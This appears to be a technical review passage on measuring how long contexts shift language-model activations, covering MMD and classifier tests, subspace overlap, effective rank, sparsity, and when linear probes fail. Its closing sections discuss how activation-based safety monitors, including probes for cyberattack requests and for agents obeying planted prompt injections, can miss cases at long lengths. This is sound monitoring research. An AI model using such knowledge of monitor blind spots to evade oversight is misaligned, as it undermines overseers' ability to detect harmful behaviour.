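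Some kernels can't detect certain differences between distributions, however much data there is. The linear kernel $k(x,y) = x \cdot y$ reduces the squared MMD to the squared distance between the two means. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) lists the Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels as examples.

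A formula in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) helps to explain why the Gaussian kernel has this property. For kernels that depend only on $x-y$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \int s(w)\,|\Phi_P(w) - \Phi_Q(w)|^2\,dw$$

Here $\Phi_P(w)$ is the average over $P$ of a wave with frequency $w$. Together, the averages at all frequencies determine the distribution. The Gaussian kernel gives every frequency a positive weight $s(w)$, so any difference between the distributions adds to the total. But it gives high frequencies very little weight, so detecting fine-grained differences may take a very large sample.

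### An example by hand

Let $P$ and $Q$ be normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5, respectively. The difference between two independent draws is normal, with a variance $v$ equal to the sum of their variances. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the average similarity between the draws is $1/\sqrt{1+v}$.

| Pair | $v$ | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both from $P$ | 2 | 0.577 |
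| Both from $Q$ | 0.5 | 0.816 |
| One from each | 1.25 | 0.667 |

The squared MMD is $0.577 + 0.816 - 2 \times 0.667$, or about 0.061. The linear kernel gives 0 because the means are equal. Comparing means alone could likewise miss the shrinking attention outputs that Li and colleagues measured.

### From a distance to a test

The permutation test estimates how large an MMD would arise by chance. As Reddi and colleagues describe it, the researcher pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "short" and "long", and recomputes the distance many times. For activations, the researcher has to shuffle whole documents. If $B$ shuffles produce $r$ distances at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(B+1)$.

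A permutation test controls the false alarm rate at any sample size, provided that the labels are interchangeable when there is no shift. The kernel bandwidth must not depend on how the activations are labeled, so it should be chosen using the pooled sample or separate reference documents.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With a characteristic kernel, power approaches 1 for any fixed difference as the samples grow, which *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) states as a known result. This result doesn't give the number of tokens needed. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, found that no test was best across their experiments, and they warn that MMD can miss subtle or localised differences.

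Suppose 1 per cent of long-context tokens move far away and the rest don't move. The squared MMD is then one ten-thousandth of its value for the moved tokens alone, and with a Gaussian kernel it can't exceed 0.0002, however far they move. A probe could still fail on those tokens, and their Mahalanobis distances would probably stand out.

### Bandwidth, scale and dimension

The median heuristic, the usual way to choose the bandwidth, sets it to the median distance between pairs of activations. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the square of this bandwidth is roughly twice the total variance of the data. A bandwidth refitted at each context length therefore grows and shrinks with the variance of the activations.

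Refitting the bandwidth can hide a change of scale. Suppose the standard deviation doubles from 1 in short contexts to 2 in long ones. The squared MMD between the two is 0.094 at a bandwidth of 1, but only 0.061 if refitting doubles the bandwidth. When both samples change scale together, refitting hides the change completely. For example, the refitted distance between code and novels stays the same if the activations for both halve. Fixing the bandwidth on held-out reference documents avoids this, though trying several values is sensible in case one makes every pair of activations look identical or unrelated.

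Standardising features raises the same problem. Dividing the features at each context length by their own standard deviation makes the two distributions in the hand-worked example identical, so the MMD is zero. Both samples should be standardised with the reference sample's mean and standard deviation.

If the activations are not standardised, a few coordinates can determine the result. For example, if 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100, that one coordinate accounts for 71 per cent of the average squared distance between two tokens. The dominant component that Delisle and Tan measured in Pythia-160M accounts for an even larger share at short context lengths.

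A Laplace kernel based on the sum of absolute differences reduces this dominance because it doesn't square the differences. In the same example, the large coordinate accounts for about 2 per cent of the distance. Standardising the coordinates also reduces the dominance, but it enlarges coordinates that barely vary and may contain mostly noise.

The number of dimensions affects MMD even when all coordinates have the same scale. Reddi and colleagues compared two normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation along a single coordinate. The KL divergence between them is 0.5 in any number of dimensions, so the amount of evidence in each observation stays constant. But with a bandwidth close to the median heuristic's, their approximation gives a squared MMD of about 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00009 in 4,096. In their simulations, the test's power fell with dimension at every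 bandwidth they tried.

Reddi and colleagues explain that some of the earlier simulations suggesting that dimension hardly matters moved the mean along every coordinate at once, which makes the problem easier as coordinates are added. The more directions the shift in a long context affects, the more closely it resembles those simulations. Hidden states also vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so tests may lose less power than they would with 4,096 independent coordinates.

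### Training a classifier to tell short from long

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test that learns which differences matter instead of relying on a fixed kernel. Applied to activations, it has five steps:

1. Label reference activations 0 and an equal number of long-context activations 1.
2. Split them into a training set and a test set, with no document in both.
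3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50 per cent, the level expected if the distributions are the same.

If there is no shift, the classifier's accuracy over $n$ independent test examples is roughly normal with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. For 1,000 examples the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55 per cent is more than three standard deviations above chance. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55 per cent, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power gives a test at the 5 per cent level about a 26 per cent chance of detecting the shift with 100 test examples and a 94 per cent chance with 1,000.

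A classifier's accuracy on its own training set can't show whether activations have shifted. A linear classifier can separate 4,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions almost however they are labelled, so it would score 100 per cent even without a shift. The test therefore has to measure accuracy on held-out data, which means it can't use the full sample. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this as a drawback, along with the statistical power lost by counting only right and wrong answers.

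These drawbacks don't necessarily make the test weak. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to distinguish machine-learning papers on different topics, using 138 to 394 test examples. Their small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of topics, while the standard MMD test detected it in 88 to 100 per cent of trials.

### Why near-perfect accuracy can be harmless

A classifier can tell two samples of activations apart if they differ enough along a single direction. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent normal coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a long context adds 6 to one of them and changes nothing else. A classifier that checks whether this coordinate exceeds 3 is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises only from 4,096 to 4,132, which is less than half the standard deviation of the squared distance.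 The scores of a linear probe that gives this coordinate no weight don't change.

Hidden states probably contain directions like this, because the position vectors that Song and Zhong measured change smoothly at lengths where the models work normally. A classifier may therefore distinguish position 2,000 from position 10,000 in a model that works normally at both. If so, high accuracy at position 100,000 could mean only that the activations encode position, as they do at shorter lengths.

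To check for this, a researcher can train the same classifier on two position ranges within the trained context length, where the probe still works. If it reaches 99 per cent accuracy there, then 99 per cent at 100,000 tokens is not evidence that the probe will fail. The researcher also can't tell from accuracy whether the shift is larger at 100,000 tokens, since adding 60 to the coordinate instead of 6 would barely raise the accuracy.

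Another option is to give the classifier only what the readout uses, such as a linear probe's score or an SAE's reconstruction error. If the same passages are run after short and long prefixes, and the classifier can tell the two cases apart from the probe's score alone, the long context has changed the probe's output. Whether that change causes errors depends on the decision threshold.

### Counting nearest neighbours

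Nearest-neighbour tests pool the samples and find each activation's nearest neighbour. Henze's test, a classic version, counts the activations whose nearest neighbour comes from the same sample. If the two samples are the same size and there is no shift, this count is about half the total number of activations.

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) found in *ASK-NN* that Henze's test lost almost all its power to detect a change of variance in high dimensions. When one sample is more tightly packed, its points tend to be the nearest neighbours of points in both samples. Almost all points in the tight sample then have neighbours from their own sample, while almost none in the wide sample do, so the overall share of same-sample neighbours is still about half, as it would be if the variance had not changed.

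ASK-NN uses only the nearest neighbours of reference activations and counts how many are also reference activations. It was the most powerful of the tests when the second sample was wider, but it signals a shift only when this count is unusually high. If long-context activations shrink, they become the nearest neighbours of the reference activations, and the count falls. A researcher who expects shrinkage can swap the two samples' roles or also treat unusually low counts as a signal.

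### p-values, effect sizes and scores for single tokens

A p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It depends on the sample size as well as the shift. A classifier accuracy of 51 per cent gives a p-value of 0.26 with 1,000 independent test tokens, 0.02 with 10,000 and less than one in a billion with 100,000.

An effect size estimates how large the difference is, and more data makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising it. Classifier accuracy is convenient because it gives a lower bound on the total variation distance $T$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+T)/2$, so a true accuracy of 75 per cent means that $T$ is at least 0.5. Squared MMD values are harder to interpret. *Bellman Contraction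 under MMD* (2026) warns that they are not comparable across kernels, and they are not comparable across bandwidths either. They are easiest to interpret next to the within-length baseline, computed with the same kernel and bandwidth.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows why it helps to report both the p-value and the estimated distance. It used MMD on text outputs to check whether companies that offered Meta's Llama models were serving the original weights. The test flagged 11 of 31 services. The estimated distances showed that some were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been, which the p-values alone could not have established.

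Neither number identifies the affected tokens. For that, Gretton and colleagues derive the witness function, which compares an activation $t$ with both samples:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i k(x_i,t) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j k(y_j,t)$$

A negative value of the witness function means that $t$ is more typical of long contexts. In the hand-worked example, the value is about $-0.19$ at the mean and $+0.08$ two units away. An activation at the mean is normal by Mahalanobis distance, but the witness function shows that such activations are more common in long contexts. A classifier's predicted probability can serve the same purpose.

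Averaging each document's token scores gives the per-document score needed for the fixed-length test of failure prediction. A classifier that relies only on token position will do badly on that test because it gives every document nearly the same score.

### Uses on hidden states

The closest published uses are for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that the facts or the supplied documents don't support. In *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) computed the MMD between activations of the prompt's tokens and those of the response's tokens, expecting unsupported responses to lie further from the prompt. They used a Laplace kernel and the outputs of up to six attention heads, which they chose using labelled examples. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 across three models and five datasets.

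Their score was one minus the p-value, averaged over the heads. They chose it partly to make texts of different lengths comparable, but length still has some effect, since the same shift produces a smaller p-value in a longer response. The score beat the raw MMD in 11 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. They computed the p-values with a wild bootstrap, which gives the tokens random weights that are correlated between neighbours. With their settings, the correlation between weights was 0.37 for adjacent tokens and below 0.01 for tokens five apart, so the bootstrap wouldn't account for a topic that persists through a long document.

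The choice of activations mattered more than the bootstrap in some cases. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the AUROC was 0.78 with selected attention heads and 0.55 with whole layers. A long-context study that measures only the residual stream could miss a shift that is clear in a few heads.

Zakharov and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the models and three of the datasets. ASK-NN had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.78, and MMD between 0.53 and 0.73. In separate tests with text embeddings, the formula for ASK-NN's p-values gave the wrong rate of false alarms, and shuffling the labels corrected the rate.

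*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) instead compared answers to the same prompt generated at different temperatures, a setting that controls randomness. With hidden states as input, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.57, close to chance, and neither the linear nor the Gaussian kernel was consistently better. The paper used only five answers at each temperature, which is little data for estimating a distance between distributions.

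None of these hidden-state studies varied context length in its main experiments. Gao and colleagues varied the length of the text outputs from 1 to 50 tokens. A kernel that counts matching tokens lost less statistical power as outputs grew longer than one that requires two outputs to be identical, but this range is far too short to support conclusions about long contexts.

Position also complicates the comparison of prompts with responses, because a response always comes after its prompt. Some of the distance between them would exist even if the answer were faithful. The distance can still separate good answers from bad ones on one dataset, with an AUROC of 0.94. This doesn't establish that the same distance, measured between short and long contexts, would predict when a model or a probe begins to fail.

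## Changes in principal subspaces, effective rank and sparsity

A kernel distance or a classifier can detect that long-context activations differ from the reference sample, but it shows little about how they differ. Principal component analysis (PCA) helps show this by finding the directions along which a sample varies most. Researchers can then check whether long contexts make activations vary along different or fewer directions.

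### Overlap between two subspaces

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the sample's covariance matrix, and the variance $\lambda_i$ along component $i$ is the matching eigenvalue. The $k$ components with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace.

A small subspace often holds much of the variance in a model's activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variance in the residual streams of six open models, whose hidden states have around 5,000 dimensions. Those figures come from tokens pooled across all layers, after each hidden state was scaled to unit length.

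Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on up to the $k$-th. Let the columns of $U_R$ and $U_L$ be the top $k$ components of the reference and long-context samples. The cosines of the principal angles $\theta_i$ are then the singular values of $U_R^\top U_L$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, average their squares to get an overlap score:

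$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It depends only on the subspaces, so swapping the first and second components doesn't change it.

Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $k/d$, because a random vector has on average a fraction $k/d of its squared length in any fixed $k$-dimensional subspace. For $k = 50$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the expected overlap is about 1.2 per cent.

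The chance level rises with $k$, which matters when the data determine $k$. Xu and colleagues compared the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, keeping enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variance. The number of components rose sharply in the middle layers, where the overlap between layers also became high. Chance can account for only part of that overlap. Their dataset has 1,854 concepts, so it can produce at most 1,853 components. In 8,192 dimensions, that gives a chance overlap of at most 23 per cent.

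The overlap also has a ceiling below 1, because two samples of contexts of the same length never give exactly the same components. This ceiling is the within-length baseline. If it is 0.80, an overlap of 0.75 between short and long contexts is a drop of 0.05, not 0.25.

### Directions of nearly equal variance

The ceiling can be low when several directions have nearly equal variance, because sampling error then determines which of them PCA ranks first.

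If two uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates have variances of 1.00 and 0.98, their estimated covariance in a sample of 10,000 independent tokens will typically be off by about 0.01. That error alone turns the first principal component by 22.5 degrees. In about one sample in six, errors in the estimated variances leave the first component closer to the direction with the smaller variance. With variances of 1.00 and 0.50, a typical covariance error turns the component by less than one degree.

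Rotating the top $k$ directions among themselves doesn't change the overlap, but replacing some of them with directions from outside the top $k$ does. Suppose an activation has 30 strong directions and 1,000 weak ones of equal variance, and the researcher sets $k = 50$. PCA finds the 30 strong directions in every sample and fills the other 20 places with nearly arbitrary combinations of the weak ones. The expected overlap between two samples from the same distribution, which is the ceiling for comparisons, is then only about 0.61. Setting $k$ to 30, where the eigenvalues drop steeply, would bring it close to 1. Real spectra often have no such drop, so it is sensible to report the overlap and its ceiling for several values of $k$.

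### Variance outside the reference subspace

Overlap treats all $k$ directions alike and ignores how much variance lies beyond them. The share of a hidden state's squared deviation that falls outside the reference subspace fills this gap:

$$r(h) = \frac{\|(I - U_R U_R^\top)(h-\mu)\|^2}{\|h-\mu\|^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the reference mean. For a whole sample, the researcher divides the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators. Subtracting the reference mean from both samples includes any shift in the long-context mean in the result, whereas subtracting each sample's own mean compares only their spread.

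The share of variance outside the leading directions rises when variance grows in many weak directions at once, a shift that overlap misses. Suppose 50 leading directions each have a variance of 18, for a total of 900, and the other 4,046 directions share a total of 100. In long contexts, the weak directions' total rises to 600. Each still has a variance of only about 0.15, so the top 50 directions are unchanged and the true overlap is 1, but the share of variance outside them has risen from 10 to 40 per cent.

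A drop in overlap with little change in the outside share usually indicates sampling noise. If each of the 1,000 weak directions in the earlier example holds 0.01 per cent of the variance, the 20 arbitrary ones together hold 0.2 per cent. Replacing all 20 lowers the overlap to 0.61 but barely changes the outside share.

As with Mahalanobis distance, the baseline has to come from held-out reference documents, because PCA chooses the subspace that best fits the sample it was fitted to. The share can also fall during a large shift, because if a long context moves activations along one of the leading directions, the denominator grows and the numerator doesn't. Researchers should therefore report the numerator as well.

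Unlike overlap, the outside share has a value for every token, so a researcher can use it in the fixed-length test of failure prediction.

### Counting the directions in use

Other measures summarise the eigenvalues and ignore which way the components point. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains effective rank as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals $d$ if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variance lies along a single line.

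Entropy-based effective rank treats the spectrum as a set of shares, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Some studies compute the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues if the data are centred. Taking the square root makes the shares more even, which gives a higher effective rank.

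| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank from eigenvalues | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

For the first row, the participation ratio is $8^2/20 = 3.2$. Raising the largest eigenvalue to 16 roughly halves it, although the other directions vary as much as before. A falling ratio may therefore mean that one direction has grown rather than that the others have collapsed. Halving every eigenvalue, as in the last row, leaves these measures unchanged, so they can't detect a uniform contraction like the one Li and colleagues' theory predicts for attention outputs. They also can't detect a rotation or a shift in the mean. The total variance and the overlap can detect some of these changes.

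### Why the samples have to match

A centred sample of $n$ tokens can't vary along more than $n-1$ directions, so small samples underestimate the dimension. For independent Gaussian tokens, the estimated participation ratio follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

If the true ratio is 500, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives an estimate of about 333 and a sample of 16,000 gives about 485. Using every token from a 1,000-token text and a 16,000-token text would therefore show a rise of 45 per cent even if the distribution were identical. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so in practice the bias is larger.

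Equal token counts don't make samples comparable if the samples contain different proportions of extreme activations. Delisle and Tan found that the first component's share of Pythia-160M's variance fell from 88 to 33 per cent, which implies that the participation ratio rose from about 1.3 to somewhere between 3 and 9. But if one extreme token per text produced that component, its share would fall to about 32 per cent simply because such tokens are 16 times rarer in a text of 2,049 tokens than in one of 128. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits the figures closely and is a strong reason to leave out the opening tokens, which occupy a region of their own.

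*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) avoids both problems by evaluating the same final 128 tokens of each document with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of context. Using all the tokens at each length would change both the tokens in the sample and the amount of text before them. The study measures prediction loss, but the design works equally well for hidden states.

### Geometry as the context grows

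Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of context directly in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 27B random walks on a six-by-six grid with an English word for each point. The model saw only the words and had to infer which points were neighbours. The researchers then compared unseen five-step walks in the first 64 tokens with others in the last 64 tokens of a context of up to 1,024 tokens.

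In layers 15 to 25, the participation ratio of the seven hidden states from each walk and the two tokens before it was 1.37 standard deviations lower late in the context than early. Elongation, defined as $1-\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, was 0.93 standard deviations higher. Late in the context, the hidden states followed a straighter path that varied mainly along one direction.

The model was also predicting the next word better. Over five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the straightness of the path correlated at 0.87 with the model's preference for neighbouring points over others. Both rose with length, so these five averages can't establish that geometry predicts performance better than token count does. But they do show that a fall in dimension can't be treated as a sign of failure.

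The link between straightness and performance held for only some kinds of text. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, the path through the answer tokens became no straighter as examples were added. For riddles it became less straight, by about one standard deviation from the first example to the eighth. Seven centred states can span at most six dimensions, so the experiment also describes short local paths. The variety of activations across a large set of documents could change differently.

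More context can also make activations from different prompts more alike. Xu and colleagues gave models worked examples, then asked them to name a concept from its description. As the number of examples increased from 1 to 24, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 74.6 to 88.0 per cent, and the subspaces it formed under different sets of examples overlapped more. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that the task and the current token together accounted for a growing share of the variance in hidden states as the context grew. If ordinary documents behave in the same way, a study will need a separate ceiling for overlap at each context length.

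In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared contexts of 15 tokens with contexts of 500 to 600 tokens in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took one token from each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages per condition. In one comparison the token was always the final full stop, which removed any effect of the token's identity. They also repeated the measurements after shuffling the words of each passage.

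The participation ratio for full stops rose and then fell in the early layers before levelling off. Passages in their normal order tended to have a higher ratio than shuffled ones, so coherent text made the hidden states more varied.

Their main plots show the ratio for ordered text minus the ratio for shuffled text of the same length. The subtraction isolates coherence well, but it also removes any effect of length that the two kinds of text share. The short condition is also a problem for studying length, because token 15 probably belongs to the separate opening region that Han and colleagues saw in Llama-2. A difference between token 15 and token 500 may therefore reflect the boundary of that region.

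The closest evidence at much greater length comes from a comparison between models. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models of 0.6 billion parameters with attention heads of 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. Models with wider heads had fewer of them, to keep the parameter count the same. They ran 300 prompts of 32K tokens through each model, averaged the singular values over prompts and three training runs, and computed the effective rank of the average.

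The models with wider heads generally had a higher effective rank, especially from layer 7 to layer 19. They also did better on RULER, a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks. Average scores over lengths from 4K to 256K rose from 31.3 to 35.5 to 41.2 as the heads got wider, though they varied a lot between runs, from 25.5 to 40.1 for the narrowest heads. The difference in rank was present before the models were trained on long texts, so long-text training can't be its only cause.

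Tokui and colleagues measured effective rank only at 32K tokens, so their results can't show how the rank changes as the context grows. In their models, better retrieval coincided with a higher rank, whereas in Gemma 2, better prediction coincided with a lower participation ratio. In the padding study by Aleksandrov and colleagues, effective rank didn't separate useful prompts from harmful ones. Researchers therefore have to establish for each task whether a change in dimension goes with success or failure.

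### Sparser final states on harder and longer inputs

Sparsity describes how unevenly a single hidden state spreads its magnitude over its coordinates. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, mainly measure it by top-$k$ energy:

$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

where $T_k$ contains the $k$ per cent of coordinates with the largest absolute values. If every coordinate has the same size, the top 5 per cent hold 5 per cent of the energy. If the coordinates are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, they hold about 28 per cent.

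Sparsity depends on the choice of axes. The vectors $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ have the same length, and a rotation turns one into the other, but the first is as sparse as possible and the second is not sparse at all. Rotating a whole set of activations can change their sparsity but not the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, so participation ratio and sparsity can change independently. Jin and colleagues also report an "effective rank", but they compute it from the squared coordinates of one vector, not from the covariance eigenvalues of a sample.

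The sparsity measurements mostly used the final layer's hidden state for the last token of the prompt. The prompts of varying length came from LongReason, a benchmark that keeps the question the same and surrounds it with 8K, 16K, 32K or 64K tokens of background. Hidden states in the final layers became sparser as the background grew, while those in the middle layers barely changed. This happened in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-1B accepts 128K tokens, so the effect doesn't require exceeding the trained context length.

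In short prompts, the final state also became sparser when mathematics problems were harder, when the context contradicted facts the model had learned, and when multiple-choice questions had 15 or 20 options instead of 10. Extra options also lengthen the prompt, but the results for harder mathematics problems and contradictions show that length isn't the only factor that affects sparsity.

A longer context doesn't always give a sparser state. Jin and colleagues put different texts before a simple question to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The top 5 per cent of coordinates held 57 per cent of the energy after a related sentence, 58 per cent after an unrelated sentence, and 76 per cent after a single random word.

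The paper's title and conclusion relate sparsity to distribution shift, but its abstract and definitions relate it to difficulty. The difference matters when using sparsity to measure shift, because a competition problem can be hard even though the model saw thousands like it in training, and a strange text can be easy to continue. A sparser state at 64K tokens could therefore mean that the activations are unfamiliar, or only that the question is harder to answer among so many distractions. Comparing its sparsity with that on short questions the model gets wrong equally often would help separate these explanations.

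Jin and colleagues offer evidence that familiarity plays a part. They trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts and tracked the top-5 energy of the training examples. In the largest model, this energy rose from 27.5 per cent to about 31.8 per cent early in training, while accuracy stayed high throughout, and then fell back to 27.8 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected of normally distributed coordinates. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was small. At 2,500 steps, the energy was 29.6 per cent for memorised facts and 30.1 per cent for the hardest new ones, even though accuracy was 81 per cent on the memorised facts and 38 per cent on the new ones.

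Haim and McNamee found that in late layers, the angle between two hidden states tracks how much their next-token predictions differ. A change in the final-layer hidden state may therefore reflect a different set of likely next tokens as much as an unusual input.

Sparsity is a weak signal for single texts, and Jin and colleagues warn that its changes may not be obvious in individual samples. When they averaged over the five difficulty levels of a mathematics test, the correlation between sparsity and difficulty exceeded 0.89. Across individual problems from a larger collection, difficulty's correlation with top-5 energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty explained about 2 and 7 per cent of the variance. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was $-0.07$, so harder problems gave slightly less sparse states. Sparsity measured at a middle layer would therefore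 be of little use as a warning for a probe or an SAE that reads that layer.

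## When probes and sparse autoencoders fail on long inputs

A linear probe reads a single direction in the activations, while most measures of shift combine every direction. To predict when a probe will fail, a researcher needs to know how much of the shift lies along the probe's direction.

### How far a shift can move a probe's score

If a long context moves the average hidden state by $\delta$, the average score of a linear probe with direction $w$ moves by $w \cdot \delta$. The Mahalanobis length of the shift limits this movement. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the reference activations, $\sigma_w = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$ the standard deviation of the probe's score over the reference sample, and $\Delta = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$ the length of the shift. Then

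$$w \cdot \delta = (\Sigma^{1/2} w) \cdot (\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta) = \sigma_w\, \Delta \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the probe's direction and the shift after whitening, which rescales the activations so that the reference sample has a variance of 1 in every direction. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the score moves by at most $\sigma_w \Delta$.

A shift of length 10 can move the score by up to 10 standard deviations, but in high dimensions the score usually moves much less. If the direction of the shift is random after whitening, then with 4,096 dimensions the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or $1/64$, so the typical movement is about 0.16 standard deviations.

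The total distance of activations from their training distribution is a poor predictor of a probe's errors, because the effect of a shift on the probe's scores depends on its direction. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed and 1 per cent of them exceed the probe's threshold. Raising the scores by 0.16 standard deviations increases the false alarm rate to 1.5 per cent, while raising them by 10 standard deviations flags practically every text. Two activation shifts of the same Mahalanobis length can produce these two results. Either shift raises the average squared distance of a token from 4,096 to 4,196, an increase of roughly one standard deviation for Gaussian activations.

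Real shifts are unlikely to be random. The most damaging shifts are proportional to $\Sigma w$. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to build a probe, sets $w = \Sigma^{-1}(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the means of the positive and negative examples and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. $\Sigma w$ is then $m_1 - m_0$, so the worst shift makes negative examples look like positive ones, or the reverse. Putting ten thousand lines of security code before a harmless question might cause such a shift.

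A better predictor is the shift along $w$, measured in reference standard deviations:

$$t = \frac{w \cdot (\mu_L - \mu)}{\sigma_w}$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\mu$ are the long-context and reference means. This is just the change in the average score, so it needs no inverse of a covariance matrix. Scores from 400 independent long documents, one token from each, give the long-context average to within about 0.05 standard deviations if the spread is similar. The spread of the scores can change too and should be reported with $t$. Comparing this measure with a length-only predictor again requires a separate score for each document.

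### A moved threshold or a lost ranking

A probe can fail on long inputs because all its scores have shifted, or because positive and negative examples have become harder to tell apart. Both problems can produce the same error rate at a fixed threshold.

A study should report both the AUROC and the errors at the original threshold for each length, because together they show whether moving the threshold would fix a failing probe. Suppose that on short texts a probe scores positive examples 4 on average and negative ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2. It then misses 2.3 per cent of the positives. If a long context lowers every score by 3, the probe misses 84 per cent of them, but the AUROC stays at 0.998 and lowering the threshold by 3 restores the original accuracy. If only the positive scores fall by 3, the probe also misses 84 per cent, but the AUROC drops to 0.76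 and no threshold restores the original accuracy.

Sometimes a probe stops ranking examples correctly even though the activations still contain the information it needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found this with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They did poorly on long answers from unfamiliar datasets and tasks, but linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately could still do well. The relation between the hidden states and correctness had changed. A simple way to check for this is to train a new probe on long-context activations and see whether it does well.

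A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests probes that predict whether a software agent will obey malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative examples, whereas an alarm depends on how the positives compare with the few highest-scoring negatives. Gao did not vary context length, and 38 cases is a small sample.

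Resetting the threshold for long inputs also takes a lot of data. Gao uses a standard result for the number $m$ of independent negative examples needed to certify a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\beta$:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, this gives 59 examples for a rate of 5 per cent and 299 for a rate of 1 per cent. At 900,000 tokens each, 299 harmless prompts contain about 270 million tokens. The guarantee holds only if these prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the probe will be used on.

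### The Gemini probes at 900,000 tokens

The best evidence on probes at extreme lengths comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose probes for cyberattack requests read the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and set each probe's threshold using short prompts. To test long inputs, they surrounded a request with the contents of software repositories until the prompt neared the model's limit of about a million tokens.

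The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. An attention probe passes each token through a small network and takes a weighted average, with softmax weights that depend on the activations. A windowed version computes this average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The table gives error rates in per cent.

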